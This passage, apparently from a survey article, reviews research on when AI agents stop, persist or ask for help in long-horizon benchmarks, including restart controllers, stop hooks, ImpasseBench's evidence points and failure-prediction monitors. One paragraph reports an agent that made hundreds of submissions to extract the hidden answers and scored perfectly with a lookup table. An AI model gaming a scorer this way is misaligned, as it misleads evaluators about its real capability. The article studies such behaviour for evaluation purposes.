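slope of the curve = share of runs still working × average rate of gain of those runs.

The equation is exact because a run's score does not change after the run stops. The table gives the values for AutoLab, with rates in points per full time budget.

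| Part of the budget | Share still working | Rate of gain while working | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 35% | 0.81 | 98.3 | 79.7 |
| 60% to 100% | 0.44 | 20.5 | 9.1 |

The slope fell by a factor of 8.8. The share of runs still working fell by a factor of 1.8, and the rate of gain among those runs fell by a factor of 4.8. Because these two factors multiply, Zheng and colleagues compare their logarithms, and on that basis attribute 28% of the flattening to runs ending.

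The remaining 72% doesn't necessarily mean that individual agents slowed down that much. The models that gained points fastest also tended to stop earliest, so the runs left in the later period came mostly from slower models.

The next table shows how this affects a comparison of the seven models. Gains exclude the first 5% of the budget, and ranks are in brackets.

| Model | Median share of budget used | Gain per declared budget | Gain per budget of working time |
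|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 51.9 (1) | 64.7 (5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 51.2 (2) | 59.9 (6) |
| Kimi K2.7 | 68% | 49.1 (3) | 71.5 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 46.4 (4) | 78.6 (3) |
| LongCat-2.0 | 99% | 43.5 (5) | 59.6 (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 41.6 (6) | 122.8 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 32.3 (7) | 118.6 (2) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rank sixth and seventh when their gains are divided by the time they were allowed, but first and second when divided by the time they worked. A user with a fixed deadline would care about gain relative to the time allowed, while one who pays for the agent's time might care more about gain relative to the time worked.

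Like trajectory efficiency, gain per working time favours agents that stop early, because most runs gain more at the start. To check for this bias, Zheng and colleagues compared all the models between 5% and 20% of the budget, when at least 77% of each model's runs were still working. Gemini 3.1 Pro still ranked first and GPT-5.5 third, so both did work fast. But their rates don't show that they would have kept up that speed if they had continued.

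### Starting again when the agent quits

When an agent stops early, the unused time can go to a fresh attempt. Zheng and colleagues tested this with the recorded runs. When a run ended early, they added another recorded run of the same model on the same task, cut it off at the original deadline, and repeated this if time remained. They kept the best score from any of the runs. Restarting raised the average score by 4.4 and 3.5 points.

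This rule can't lower the score, since it leaves the first run unchanged and keeps the best result. But it uses extra working time, which averaged 26% and 20% of a task's budget on the two benchmarks. For a fairer test, Zheng and colleagues compared the rule with running two shorter attempts that used the same total time. On AutoLab, the rule scored 0.8 points higher, which could be chance. On FrontierSWE, it scored 9.6 points higher, probably because the shorter attempts ended while some runs were still making progress.

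The replay depends on several assumptions:

- An agent would behave the same way if the software told it that only part of the budget remained. This is plausible because agents rarely checked the clock, but nobody tested it.
- Setting up a new attempt and grading its work take no time, so the real gain would be somewhat smaller.
- Every early ending on FrontierSWE counts as a quit, although some may have had other causes.
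- There are at most three recorded runs to draw on. In 18% and 31% of cases, these ran out with time left, so further restarts might have added more.

The rule also needs a reliable way to choose the best attempt. When it returned the last attempt instead, scores were 7.7 and 8.6 points lower than with a single run.

When Zheng and colleagues also restarted runs that hadn't improved for 20% of the budget, the score fell by 4.6 and 11.5 points compared with restarting only when the agent quit. A restart discards the work in progress, and many of these runs could still have improved a lot.

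They also built a controller that uses headroom. It regularly looks up how much other models gained from a similar position and ends the run if the expected gain per unit of time is too low. If the agent quits first, the controller starts a new run. Using half the budget on average, this controller scored 5.9 and 5.4 points higher than the best of the simpler methods. A version that used the length of the dry spell instead of headroom gained only 2.6 and 1.2 points.

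On AutoLab, the controller mainly helped models that worked for a long time, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gained 14.2 points. It made little difference to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tended to stop early. Restarting GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro after they quit already added 13.4 and 7.3 points, respectively.

The controller needs results from other models on the same task. When Zheng and colleagues used the highest possible score as the reference instead, the gain was 2.4 points on AutoLab and not clearly different from zero on FrontierSWE.

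### Removing the option to stop

Software can also make the agent continue in the same run, which preserves its work. *PaperBench* (2025) provides an early test, in which agents had up to 12 hours to replicate a machine-learning paper. Most of the models often stopped early, saying either that they were done or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve. A second version of the agent had no way to end the run and was prompted to work in small pieces.

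| Model | Could end the run | Could not end the run |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The scores are averages over 20 papers. The two OpenAI models improved considerably, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the one model that didn't often finish early, got worse. Because the prompts changed along with the option to stop, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The new prompts probably suited the OpenAI models better.

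Extending o1's time limit alone, from 12 hours to 36, raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. On a subset of papers where researchers tracked its progress, its score mostly levelled off after the first hour.

Newer models have made better use of long runs. *EdgeBench* uses a stop hook, which intercepts an agent's attempt to finish and tells it to continue. Claude Opus 4.8's average score across 134 tasks rose from 39.0 after two hours to 48.1 after six and 51.3 after twelve. For the five models tested, between 26% and 39% of the improvement from hour two to hour twelve came after hour six. EdgeBench's agents, unlike PaperBench's, received scores on their submissions during the run, which may also explain part of the difference.

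A best score can rise through luck alone if an agent makes enough attempts. To test for this, EdgeBench compared one 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs on 17 tasks. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the separate runs scored 36.1, so the agent benefited from its earlier work.

This advantage depends on the task. Hu and colleagues compared one long run with the best of four runs a quarter as long, using two models and six tasks from Infrathon, their benchmark of software for training and running AI models. The best short run reached 103% of the long run's score on tasks involving a single computation, but only 77% on tasks involving a whole system.

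Infrathon also uses a stop hook, with budgets of 12 or 24 hours. In 135 of its 150 runs, the best score improved during the second half of the budget. The median gain in these runs was about 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. In 51 runs, a new best score came after at least a quarter of the budget had passed without one. Qwen 3.8 Flash, for example, went 6.8 hours without improving on a score of 6.05 and then reached 8.58. A rule that ended runs after six hours without improvement would have stopped this run before that gain.

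Hu and colleagues describe three runs in which the agent declared its work complete and the hook made it continue. The scores then rose by 7.3%, 14.0% and 24.8%. The team selected these cases, so they show that making the agent continue can lead to a large gain, but not how often it does.

Sometimes making an agent continue doesn't improve its result. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an external program that rejected an agent's apparently finished work and made it test combinations it hadn't tried. The final answer was still the original baseline. The extra search may have made that conclusion more reliable, but it would add nothing to a measure based only on the best score.

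How the software keeps an agent going can also matter. EdgeBench compared its standard stop hook with two alternatives on 14 tasks. In one, the agent set a goal at the start and marked it complete only after checking the work. In the other, the software repeatedly started the agent afresh in the same workspace, with a file of progress notes.

| Model | Stop hook | Explicit goal | Fresh starts with notes |
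|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.6 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.1 | 31.8 | 27.6 |

The differences for GPT-5.5 are small. GPT-5.4 gained 5.7 points from an explicit goal, but two of the 14 tasks account for 4.7 of those points, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

Longer runs also give agents more opportunities to exploit the scoring. While developing EdgeBench, the researchers found an agent that made more than 400 submissions on a fluid-dynamics task and used the reported errors to work out the hidden answers. It then scored a perfect 1.000 with a lookup table, while the best physics-based solution scored 0.165. The researchers revised or removed tasks with such flaws. If a task still had such a flaw, an estimate of the progress lost by stopping early would include gains from this kind of cheating.

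## Stopping when the task cannot be finished

An agent may be unable to raise its score even when a run has plenty of headroom. If it has to fix a file that it lacks permission to change, more work won't help, and it should stop and ask someone for access. But first it has to attempt the edit, fail, and look for a permitted workaround. To judge whether it stopped at the right time, an evaluator needs to find the step by which the run had produced enough evidence that the agent couldn't finish the task.

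### The evidence point

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mark this step in ImpasseBench, a set of 102 bug repairs from ten Python projects. All the repairs are possible in a normal environment, but the team adds one of twelve conditions and gives the agent 80 steps. Six conditions are persistent faults, such as a read-only disk, that only outside help can remove. Three prevent testing but still let the agent edit the code. Two are temporary faults that clear after one or two failed calls. In the last condition, the reported bug is already absent, and the agent should say so.

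For each fault, the team wrote a card that the agent never sees, listing what the agent must observe before the evidence is sufficient. A program checks the run against the card using fixed rules, without a language model. The first step that meets every requirement is the evidence point, *t*\*. These are four of the rules:

| Persistent fault | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Read-only disk | One error message saying that the disk is read-only |
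| Source code that belongs to the administrator account | A denied edit, plus either a check of who owns the files or a refused attempt to change their permissions |
| Missing software package | A failed import that names the package, plus a refused attempt to install or download it |
| Lost connection to the working environment | Three failed calls in a row |

A handoff is premature if the agent stops before the evidence point *t*\* under a persistent fault, or before retrying under a temporary one. Over-persistence means the agent continues after *t*\* when only outside help can restore progress. Temporary faults have no evidence point because the agent should retry and carry on.

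When an agent is stuck in a household simulator, an evaluator could judge its early exit only by comparing the run with a second one that continued. The evidence point depends only on what the agent saw in the first run, so an evaluator can find it without a second.

### One blocked run, with and without a way to ask for help

ImpasseBench measures over-persistence by counting the valid tool calls after *t*\*, *N*(post), and dividing them by the steps that were left:

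*S* = *N*(post) / (*B* − *t*\*)

The budget *B* is 80 steps. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to repair sqlparse, a library that parses database queries, but the source folder belonged to the administrator account. The agent encountered the fault at step 12, and at step 13 it had sufficient evidence that the task could not be finished. It then made 67 more calls and ran out of steps, so *S* = 67/(80 − 13) = 100%.

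In a second run on the same task, the agent also had a tool for handing the problem to a person. It reached the evidence point at step 12 but made 30 more calls before asking for help at step 43. *S* was 30/(80 − 12) = 44%, roughly half the share of the remaining budget that the agent used without the tool.

*S* doesn't measure how much of the work after *t*\* was useless. An agent may need a few more calls to save its changes or record its findings, so the best value of *S* is often slightly above zero.

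### What agents did once they had the evidence

Chen and colleagues recorded 19,371 runs by eight models, with and without the handoff tool. Under persistent faults and without the tool, 98.6% of runs collected sufficient evidence, after about 7.5 steps on average. The agents then made an average of 38.9 further calls, and about a third of the runs used up the budget. Every undesired action the team detected in these runs came after the agent had collected sufficient evidence.

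Even without the handoff tool, agents could end the run and state that they had not verified their work. Adding the tool cut the share of runs that exhausted the budget from 34.0% to 6.7% and the calls after *t*\* from 38.9 to 17.5. The evidence point stayed at about 7.5 steps, so agents reacted to the problem faster but didn't find it sooner. The tool came with an instruction to use it for persistent faults, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

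The averages combine models that behaved very differently. In this table, arrows show the change when the team added the tool.

| Model | Runs cut off at a limit | Calls after *t*\* | Runs that used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% → 25.8% | 66 → 36 | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% → 13.8% | 68 → 23 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% → 12.2% | 60 → 29 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% → 0.5% | 56 → 14 | 94% |
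| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% → 0.4% | 22 → 18 | 49% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% → 0% | 15 → 14 | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% → 0% | 11 → 4 | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% → 0% | 10 → 2 | 94% |

Four models often ran out of steps, and the other four almost never did. Skill at repairing code doesn't explain the split. In runs without a fault, Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired 67.6% of the bugs and Qwen3-Coder 30B repaired 43.1%, yet Gemini made almost four times as many calls as Qwen after the evidence point.

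### When someone answers the request

Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely asked for help, and usually ended by declaring its work complete but unverified. The team therefore tried a program that watches for error messages. When the messages form a recognisable pattern, the program reminds the model of them and offers a partly completed form for requesting help. On 102 new tasks, each with five persistent faults, the model asked for help in 42.5% of runs, up from 16.3%.

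In this experiment, no run could succeed until a script removed the fault after the first request. The agent could then use its remaining steps. With the reminders, the share of runs that ended in a correct repair rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The average number of steps also rose slightly, from 30.4 to 32.1, because more agents resumed work. A metric based only on saved steps would therefore not have measured the benefit of the better stopping decisions.

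A request for help must also give the person answering it enough information to act on. A language model rated 3,149 requests from the main experiment and judged that 74% did. Nearly all of them named the fault and the help required, but 36% left partly unclear what the agent had already done or tested. Chen and colleagues haven't compared these ratings with human ratings.

### Handing over a problem that would have cleared

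The handoff tool also made some agents stop too soon. In one of the two temporary faults, the working environment fails for two calls and then recovers. In ten of the 816 runs with this fault, the agent asked for help and submitted no repair. Nine of these ten runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra and one was by Kimi K2.5.

Across both temporary faults, Terra's success rate fell from 70.1% (143 of 204 runs) to 63.7% (130 of 204). The nine premature handoffs can't account for all 13 lost repairs, because five of those occurred under the other temporary fault, a Git command that fails once, where Terra made none. The overall fall wasn't statistically significant, so some of it may be chance.

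In all ten handoffs, the first call to fail was an edit. Terra and Kimi carried on in 14 other runs where the first failed call was also an edit, and eight of those runs ended in a correct repair. At that rate, the ten abandoned runs would have produced roughly six correct repairs if they had continued. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since runs were not randomly assigned to them.

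Averaged over all eight models, the repair rate under this fault fell by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.8 to a rise of 0.7. That is a small loss in exchange for the steps saved under persistent faults, but a fault that clears after two calls is a mild test of whether agents keep trying long enough.

### Who decides that the evidence is sufficient

The rule of three failed connections shows how much *t*\* depends on the people who write the cards. Three is the right number in ImpasseBench because the temporary version of the fault always clears after two, but an agent has no way of knowing this. If a real outage lasted five calls, an agent that gave up after the third would have stopped too soon, even though its evidence would be sufficient under the card's rule. Chen and colleagues describe the thresholds as rules of the experiment, not as general limits on useful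 retries.

The evidence point also doesn't prove that the agent can do nothing more. The missing-package fault counts as persistent, but in the experiment with reminders, Qwen3-Coder 30B repaired the code correctly in almost half of the runs with this fault, without asking for help. It could still edit the code even though it couldn't run all of it. In the main experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the evidence point at step 3 of one run with this fault and made 77 more calls, which gives an *S* of 100%. Those calls included changes to the source code, and some may have been useful.

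This problem has little effect on the averages, because only 6% of the runs with persistent faults had a missing package. For the other five faults in the reminder experiment, no repair could succeed until the script removed the fault, so the label seems sound. For the three faults that prevent only testing, the agent often has useful edits left to make after *t*\*, and the team excludes these faults from its main figures on over-persistence.

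Even the team's own accounts of a run can differ. The opening illustration of *Knowing When to Stop* seems to show the sqlparse run described above, but it puts the evidence point at step 5 instead of step 13. With the earlier point, *S* would still be about 100%, because the agent kept making calls until the budget ran out, but the number of calls after the evidence point would rise from 67 to as many as 75.

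### Do the injected faults resemble real ones?

Chen and colleagues based their faults on documented operating-system errors and studies of failed software builds. The faults are realistic in that sense, but each run contains only one, and the agent can see its error messages. Real tools can also fail without an error, and *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) gives the example of a truncated result. Rules based on error messages couldn't place *t*\* in such a run. The finding that 98.6% of runs collected sufficient evidence therefore applies to visible faults, and the figure for silent ones is probably lower.

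An evaluator also can't fix the evidence point in advance for each fault, because the agent chooses where to look. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) fed agents false information in simulated airline and retail tasks. Evidence against the false information appeared in 44 of the runs in which the agent relied on it. In 17 of these 44 runs, the evidence came before the agent first used the affected fact, and in the other 27 it came only afterwards. This supports identifying the evidence point from each run, as ImpasseBench does.

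However, such moments can be difficult to find automatically. He and colleagues report that automated analysis could determine whether an agent had relied on the false information, but could not reliably identify when it first did so. Detection is easier in ImpasseBench because its program searches for known error messages.

### Declining a task that the agent should not complete

Research on abstention studies a related decision, whether an agent should carry out a task at all. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such as a missing tool or two records that disagree. The agent should complete one task in each pair and decline the other or ask for clarification. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero.

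This design tests for stopping too readily much more thoroughly than ImpasseBench does with its two temporary faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but they made different errors. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and declined 65.4% of the others. Opus acted correctly on 76.5% of the first group and declined 79.0% of the second.

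In some pairs, the reason to decline appeared only during the run. When agents failed to decline in these pairs, tool output had already shown them the problem 74% of the time. This agrees with the main finding from ImpasseBench, though the tasks and the kind of scoring were different.

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses the design of each task to define its evidence point, the first moment when decisive evidence is available. On 64 impossible or ambiguous terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 84.4% but responded correctly in 40.6%. A correct response had to give the right reason and contain no invented result, so the gap includes more than failures to stop.

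They also used automated search to find better prompts and control software for the model. One search, on customer-service tasks, rewarded only correct refusals. On new tasks, the resulting agent correctly handled 8 of 32 impossible requests, the same as before the search, but completed only 9 of 32 feasible ones, down from 19. A second search also rewarded completing feasible tasks, and its agent completed 19. Each agent attempted each task only once, but the drop from 19 to 9 is large enough to take seriously.

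When a task has several obstacles, an evaluator can score each request for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses the harmonic mean of precision, the share of an agent's questions that address a real obstacle, and recall, the share of obstacles that its questions resolve. An agent that asks four questions, two of them relevant, and resolves two of three obstacles has 50% precision and 67% recall, for a combined score of 57%. Asking about everything lowers precision, and never asking brings recall to zero.

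### Tasks that are impossible from the start

Sometimes the evidence that a task cannot be finished is available before the first step. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran three models on tool-using tasks and noted which tools every successful run had used. They then removed those tools and told nine models to judge, before starting, whether the task was feasible. The share of cases in which a model wrongly chose to continue ranged from 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B).

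Human reviewers checked a sample of the altered tasks and confirmed that about 94% were infeasible. The rest presumably had a solution that none of the recorded runs had used. Up to about 6 percentage points of each error rate could therefore come from tasks the model was right to continue, which matters more for GPT-5.5 than for Qwen3.5-9B.

According to Liu and colleagues, *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) adapts shopping, terminal and question-answering tasks so that some cannot be finished, either because of the instruction or because something is missing from the environment. It then measures whether agents stop and how quickly.

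### Runs that are merely likely to fail

*BAGEN* uses a looser meaning of "impossible". The researchers record a complete run, then show the same model the history up to each turn and ask how much more of its budget it will need, or whether success is now impossible. If the agent failed to finish within the budget, "impossible" is the correct answer at every turn, including the first, when the agent may have had no evidence of trouble. An evaluator using *t*\* would not count that first answer as an error.

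In failed runs, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this rate fell sharply only in the last fifth. Even so, ending each run at the first prediction of "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

*BAGEN* reports the false-abort rate as a share of turns, not runs. GPT-5.2 gave a false alarm at 6.6% of the turns in successful runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 2.2%. Because one alarm is enough to end a run, the share of successful runs lost can be much higher. For example, if ten successful runs have ten turns each and four of the runs contain one false alarm each, the rate is 4%, but stopping at the first alarm would lose 40% of the successes.

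Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *StopLoss* that a stopping rule based on budget-dependent labels may also cut off a slow run that would eventually pass. They train their monitor on whether the finished run passed its tests, regardless of the resources it used. These labels don't depend on a budget, but a failed run still doesn't show that the agent couldn't do the task.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two Django repairs that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates can rank the 20 runs well, because most failures belong to the harder task. Across all pairs of one failed and one successful run, it gives the failed run the higher risk 90% of the time, counting ties as half. When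 both runs are attempts at the same task, it gives them equal risk, so the figure falls to 50%.

Early in a run, monitors that read it could identify hard tasks but could barely predict whether a particular attempt would fail. Given a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, they ranked the failed one as riskier only 50 to 55% of the time, little better than chance.

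## Comparing stopping rules: steps saved against progress lost

Ending any run early saves steps, so even a monitor that predicts failure poorly will save some. Evaluators therefore have to compare the steps a stopping rule saves with the progress it loses. Redundancy steps (RS) covers only the steps and progress degradation (PD) only the progress, in different units, so neither metric can rank two rules by itself.

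### Trade-off curves and break-even prices

One way to compare stopping rules is to plot steps saved against progress lost. A rule is clearly better than another if it saves more steps and loses less progress. When Lu and colleagues tested Llama 70B on ALFWorld, the exit instruction saved 5.2 steps and lost 13.7 points of progress rate, while the checker did better on both measures, saving 5.6 steps and losing 1.8 points. The combined method saved only 2.0 steps but gained 2.9 points, so choosing between it and the checker depends on how much progress a saved step is worth.

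Deciding how much progress each saved step is worth makes that judgement explicit. A rule is worth using if this value is greater than the break-even value, which is the progress lost divided by the steps saved. Lu and colleagues don't calculate break-even values, but their averages are enough to work them out for the checker.

| | Llama 70B on ALFWorld | Llama 8B on BabyAI |
|---|---|---|
| Steps saved | 5.6 | 20.5 |
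| Fall in average progress rate | 1.8 points | 29.2 points |
| **Break-even price** | **0.32 points per step** | **1.42 points per step** |
| Progress degradation | 8.7 points | 30.5 points |
| Price based on progress degradation | 1.55 points per step | 1.49 points per step |

Someone who would give up one point of progress to save a step should use the checker on ALFWorld but not on BabyAI. If the calculation of progress lost per step saved uses PD instead of the fall in average progress, the checker looks slightly worse on ALFWorld than on BabyAI. Most of that PD is probably noise, so the calculation should use the fall in average progress.

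The checker's ALFWorld figure of 0.32 points lost per step saved is uncertain. If the standard error of the 1.8-point loss is about 3 points, the true figure could be anywhere from below zero to about 1.4. It also depends on which method the checker is compared with. Compared with the combined method, the checker saves another 3.6 steps and loses another 4.7 points, or 1.31 points per step. Unless the combined method's gain was due to chance, 0.32 greatly understates the progress lost per step saved by choosing the checker.

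These figures also leave out the compute used by the checker, which called the model after every step. On ALFWorld, it made about 13 calls per run to save 5.6 steps. If each check uses a quarter as much compute as a step, the net saving falls to about 2.2 steps, and the progress lost per step saved rises to 0.8 points. If a check uses more than about 42% as much compute as a step, there is no net saving. Lu and colleagues suggest checking every two to five steps in practice, which would use less compute but delay some exits.

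### Including the cost of monitoring

Liang and colleagues include this cost in a single measure, cost per retained solve. It is the total cost of running and monitoring the agent, divided by the number of successful runs that the monitor doesn't stop. Compared with letting every run finish, it changes by a factor of

(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*).

A monitor lowers the cost per solve only if *g* > *m* + *r*, where *g* is the share of execution cost it avoids, *m* is the cost of monitoring as a share of the original execution cost, and *r* is the share of successful runs it wrongly stops.

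A monitor can predict failure well and still raise the cost per solved task. Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor of failure in the study when it monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Stopping runs early avoided 16.0% of the execution cost, but the monitor's checks added 44.9%, and it stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. Each solved task therefore cost (1 − 0.160 + 0.449)/(1 − 0.043) = 1.35 times as much as without a monitor.

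With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, 425 complete runs cost $28.44, and checking them with GPT-5.6 Sol cost another $33.20. StopLoss, Liang and colleagues' own set of small models, cost $0.44. It kept 99.0% of the successes and lowered the cost per solve by 4.5%.

A stopping rule can lower the cost per solve while losing many solves. On SWE-bench Pro, StopLoss reduced Luna's cost per solve by 24.2% and total spending by about 45%, but of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, it stopped 40. This is a good trade for someone who can spend the savings on other, similar tasks, unless they need those 40 bugs fixed.

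### Monitors that predict failure

*AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs alongside an agent on a laptop and predicts whether the agent will fail. The monitor tracks the probabilities the agent's model gave to its least likely output tokens, the length of each output, and the overlap between neighbouring steps, which can reveal a loop. A small decision-tree model uses these features to decide once, after a chosen step, whether to end the run.

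Ruan and colleagues instead use the model's internal activations to decide when to stop, and can end a run after any of its first six rounds. Because a single false alarm ends a run, they limit the total share of runs stopped across all six rounds that would have succeeded, and search for the best way to divide that limit between rounds.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes FailFast, which needs only text as input. Its language model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. The model was trained to predict the final outcome and how many of the relevant hidden tests the current patch would pass.

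| Monitor | Successful runs wrongly stopped | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| AgentStop | Under 5% | 15–20% of energy wasted on failures |
| Activation probes, Ruan and colleagues | About 5% | 14–45% of generated tokens |
| Activation probes, Ruan and colleagues | About 10% | 25–60% of generated tokens |
| FailFast | About 5% | 15–20% of all tokens |
| FailFast | About 25% | 32–50% of all tokens |

The savings aren't directly comparable. Pham and colleagues measure energy wasted on failed runs, not total energy, and add to it the energy spent on successful runs that the monitor wrongly stops. The agents and tasks also differ, and a monitor can save more when the agent fails often.

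Wang and colleagues tested three rules on the same coding runs by Qwen3.6-27B, which allows a fairer comparison. One is AgentStop, which they extended to check throughout the run, and another uses only the number of steps so far. The table shows the trade-off curves, with lost successes calculated from the published alarm rates.

| Target share of successes wrongly stopped | Fall in success rate with FailFast | Tokens saved: FailFast | AgentStop | Step count |
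|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 points | 20.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 6.6 points | 28.0% | 24.3% | 22.1% |
| 15% | 9.8 points | 37.5% | 28.4% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 13.0 points | 44.9% | 31.7% | 29.6% |
| 25% | 16.0 points | 49.0% | 37.2% | 33.7% |

FailFast saved the most at every setting, but a rule that only counted steps achieved over half of its savings. Comparing a monitor only with uninterrupted runs would therefore attribute to it savings that a simple time limit could have produced.

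The curve also shows when a rule becomes too aggressive. At the 5% setting, FailFast loses 0.16 points of success for each per cent of tokens it saves. Moving from the 20% setting to the 25% setting saves another 4.1% of tokens but loses another 3.0 points, or 0.73 points for each per cent saved. Skipping tasks at random would lose less, about 0.67 points for each per cent saved, because the agent solves 66.6% of tasks without a monitor.

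Evaluators also need many successful runs to verify a low rate of wrongful stops. Ruan and colleagues calculate that evaluators need at least 149 successful runs to certify with 95% confidence that a rule keeps 98% of successes, even if the rule stops none of those runs. Certifying at the same confidence that it keeps 99% takes at least 299.

### Why an accurate alarm may not help

An alarm can also trigger a fresh attempt with the steps that remain. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) show that the alarm's accuracy doesn't determine whether this raises the success rate. For a single task, the change is

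*G* = (1 − *q*)*τp* − *qφ*(1 − *p*).

Here *q* is the chance that the current run would succeed if it continued, and *p* is the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed with the remaining budget. *τ* is the share of failing runs that trigger the alarm, and *φ* is the share of successful runs that do. The first term is the gain from stopping runs that would have failed, when the fresh attempt succeeds. The second is the loss from stopping runs that would have succeeded, when the fresh attempt fails.

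Suppose half of the runs would succeed if left alone, and an alarm flags 90% of the runs that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed. The effect of restarting the flagged runs then depends on how often a fresh attempt succeeds in the time left. If it never does, restarting lowers the success rate by 5 points. If it succeeds 10% of the time, restarting makes no difference, and if it succeeds 80% of the time, restarting adds 35 points. Even a perfect alarm can add only (1 − *q*)*p*, where *q* is the share of runs that would succeed if left alone and *p* is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds, so it gains nothing when *p* is zero.

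FailFast's results illustrate the same point with real agents. The published percentages imply that, at the 25% setting, FailFast stopped 194 of every 500 runs. Of those, 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. Wang and colleagues then tried two kinds of restart after the same alarms.

| | Start from scratch | Offer the old edits |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs rescued | 23 | 33 |
| Successful runs lost | 22 | 7 |
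| Change in success rate | +0.2 points | +5.2 points |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

In the second version, the new attempt could inspect the stopped run's code changes and apply them if they seemed useful. This version did better mostly because it lost fewer successes after false alarms, rather than because it rescued more failures. It also used many more tokens, so the larger budget may explain part of its advantage.

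Jain and Vedam also tested a fixed rule on issues from SymPy, a mathematics library. The rule abandoned unfinished runs after 16 model calls and gave the remaining 14 to a fresh attempt. Based on recorded runs, it would have raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate on seven issues by 2.3 points. That entire gain came from one failed run on an issue that Luna usually solved quickly. On 12 further issues, the rule gained nothing, and in one group it lost 4 points.

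The same rule would have cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate from 68.6% to 26.3%, because many of its successful runs took more than 16 calls. Even a perfect alarm at that point wouldn't have helped, because no recorded attempt succeeded within 14 calls on the issues where some of its runs failed.

Jain and Vedam then computed intervals for the success rates of continuing and restarting at several points in each task, to check whether the data could show which was better at each point. None of the 103 comparisons was conclusive. Each model attempted each task only five times, so this reflects the small sample more than the merits of restarting. They also didn't test a trained monitor, so their experiments don't contradict FailFast's results.

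### Comparing restarts at equal cost

A restart rule that uses extra tokens should be compared with other uses of those tokens. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 147,002 recorded coding runs from four combinations of model and framework. In the main test, a rule could stop a run after 20,000 tokens and restart it from scratch, but the two attempts together could use at most 75,000 tokens. The paper compared a trained monitor with restarting the same share of runs at random and with letting every run continue.

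| Framework and model | Continue | Restart when the monitor advises | Restart at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

Continuing solved more tasks in every case and used fewer tokens on average. A restart has to repeat the exploration already done in the first attempt, and has only 55,000 tokens left to finish.

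Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 224 combinations of token caps and alarm thresholds. In 216 of them, continuing used fewer tokens or succeeded more often, and was no worse on the other measure. Seven others were exact ties. Half of the combinations had caps of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, which left too few tokens for almost any restart to finish. With caps of 75,000 and 100,000 tokens, continuing still did better in 111 of the 112 combinations.

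With Qwen3.5, the monitor still beat random restarts. Like the monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested, it could identify hard tasks but not failing attempts. Stopping a run on a task the agent never solves loses no successes, while random restarts also interrupt runs that would have succeeded on easier tasks.

Srinivasan and colleagues measured how much of the monitor's advantage came from choosing tasks and how much came from choosing attempts within a task. With SWE-agent, choosing tasks accounted for 1.75 of the 1.98 points. A developer could instead try to identify hard tasks from the bug report, before using any tokens.

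The researchers also trained a version of FailFast's monitor. After 20,000 tokens, it ranked attempts at the same task correctly only 50% of the time. A simpler monitor reached 56% after 60,000 tokens, but only 23% of the runs were still going by then. To leave time for a second attempt, a monitor has to act early, when it has little information for judging the first.

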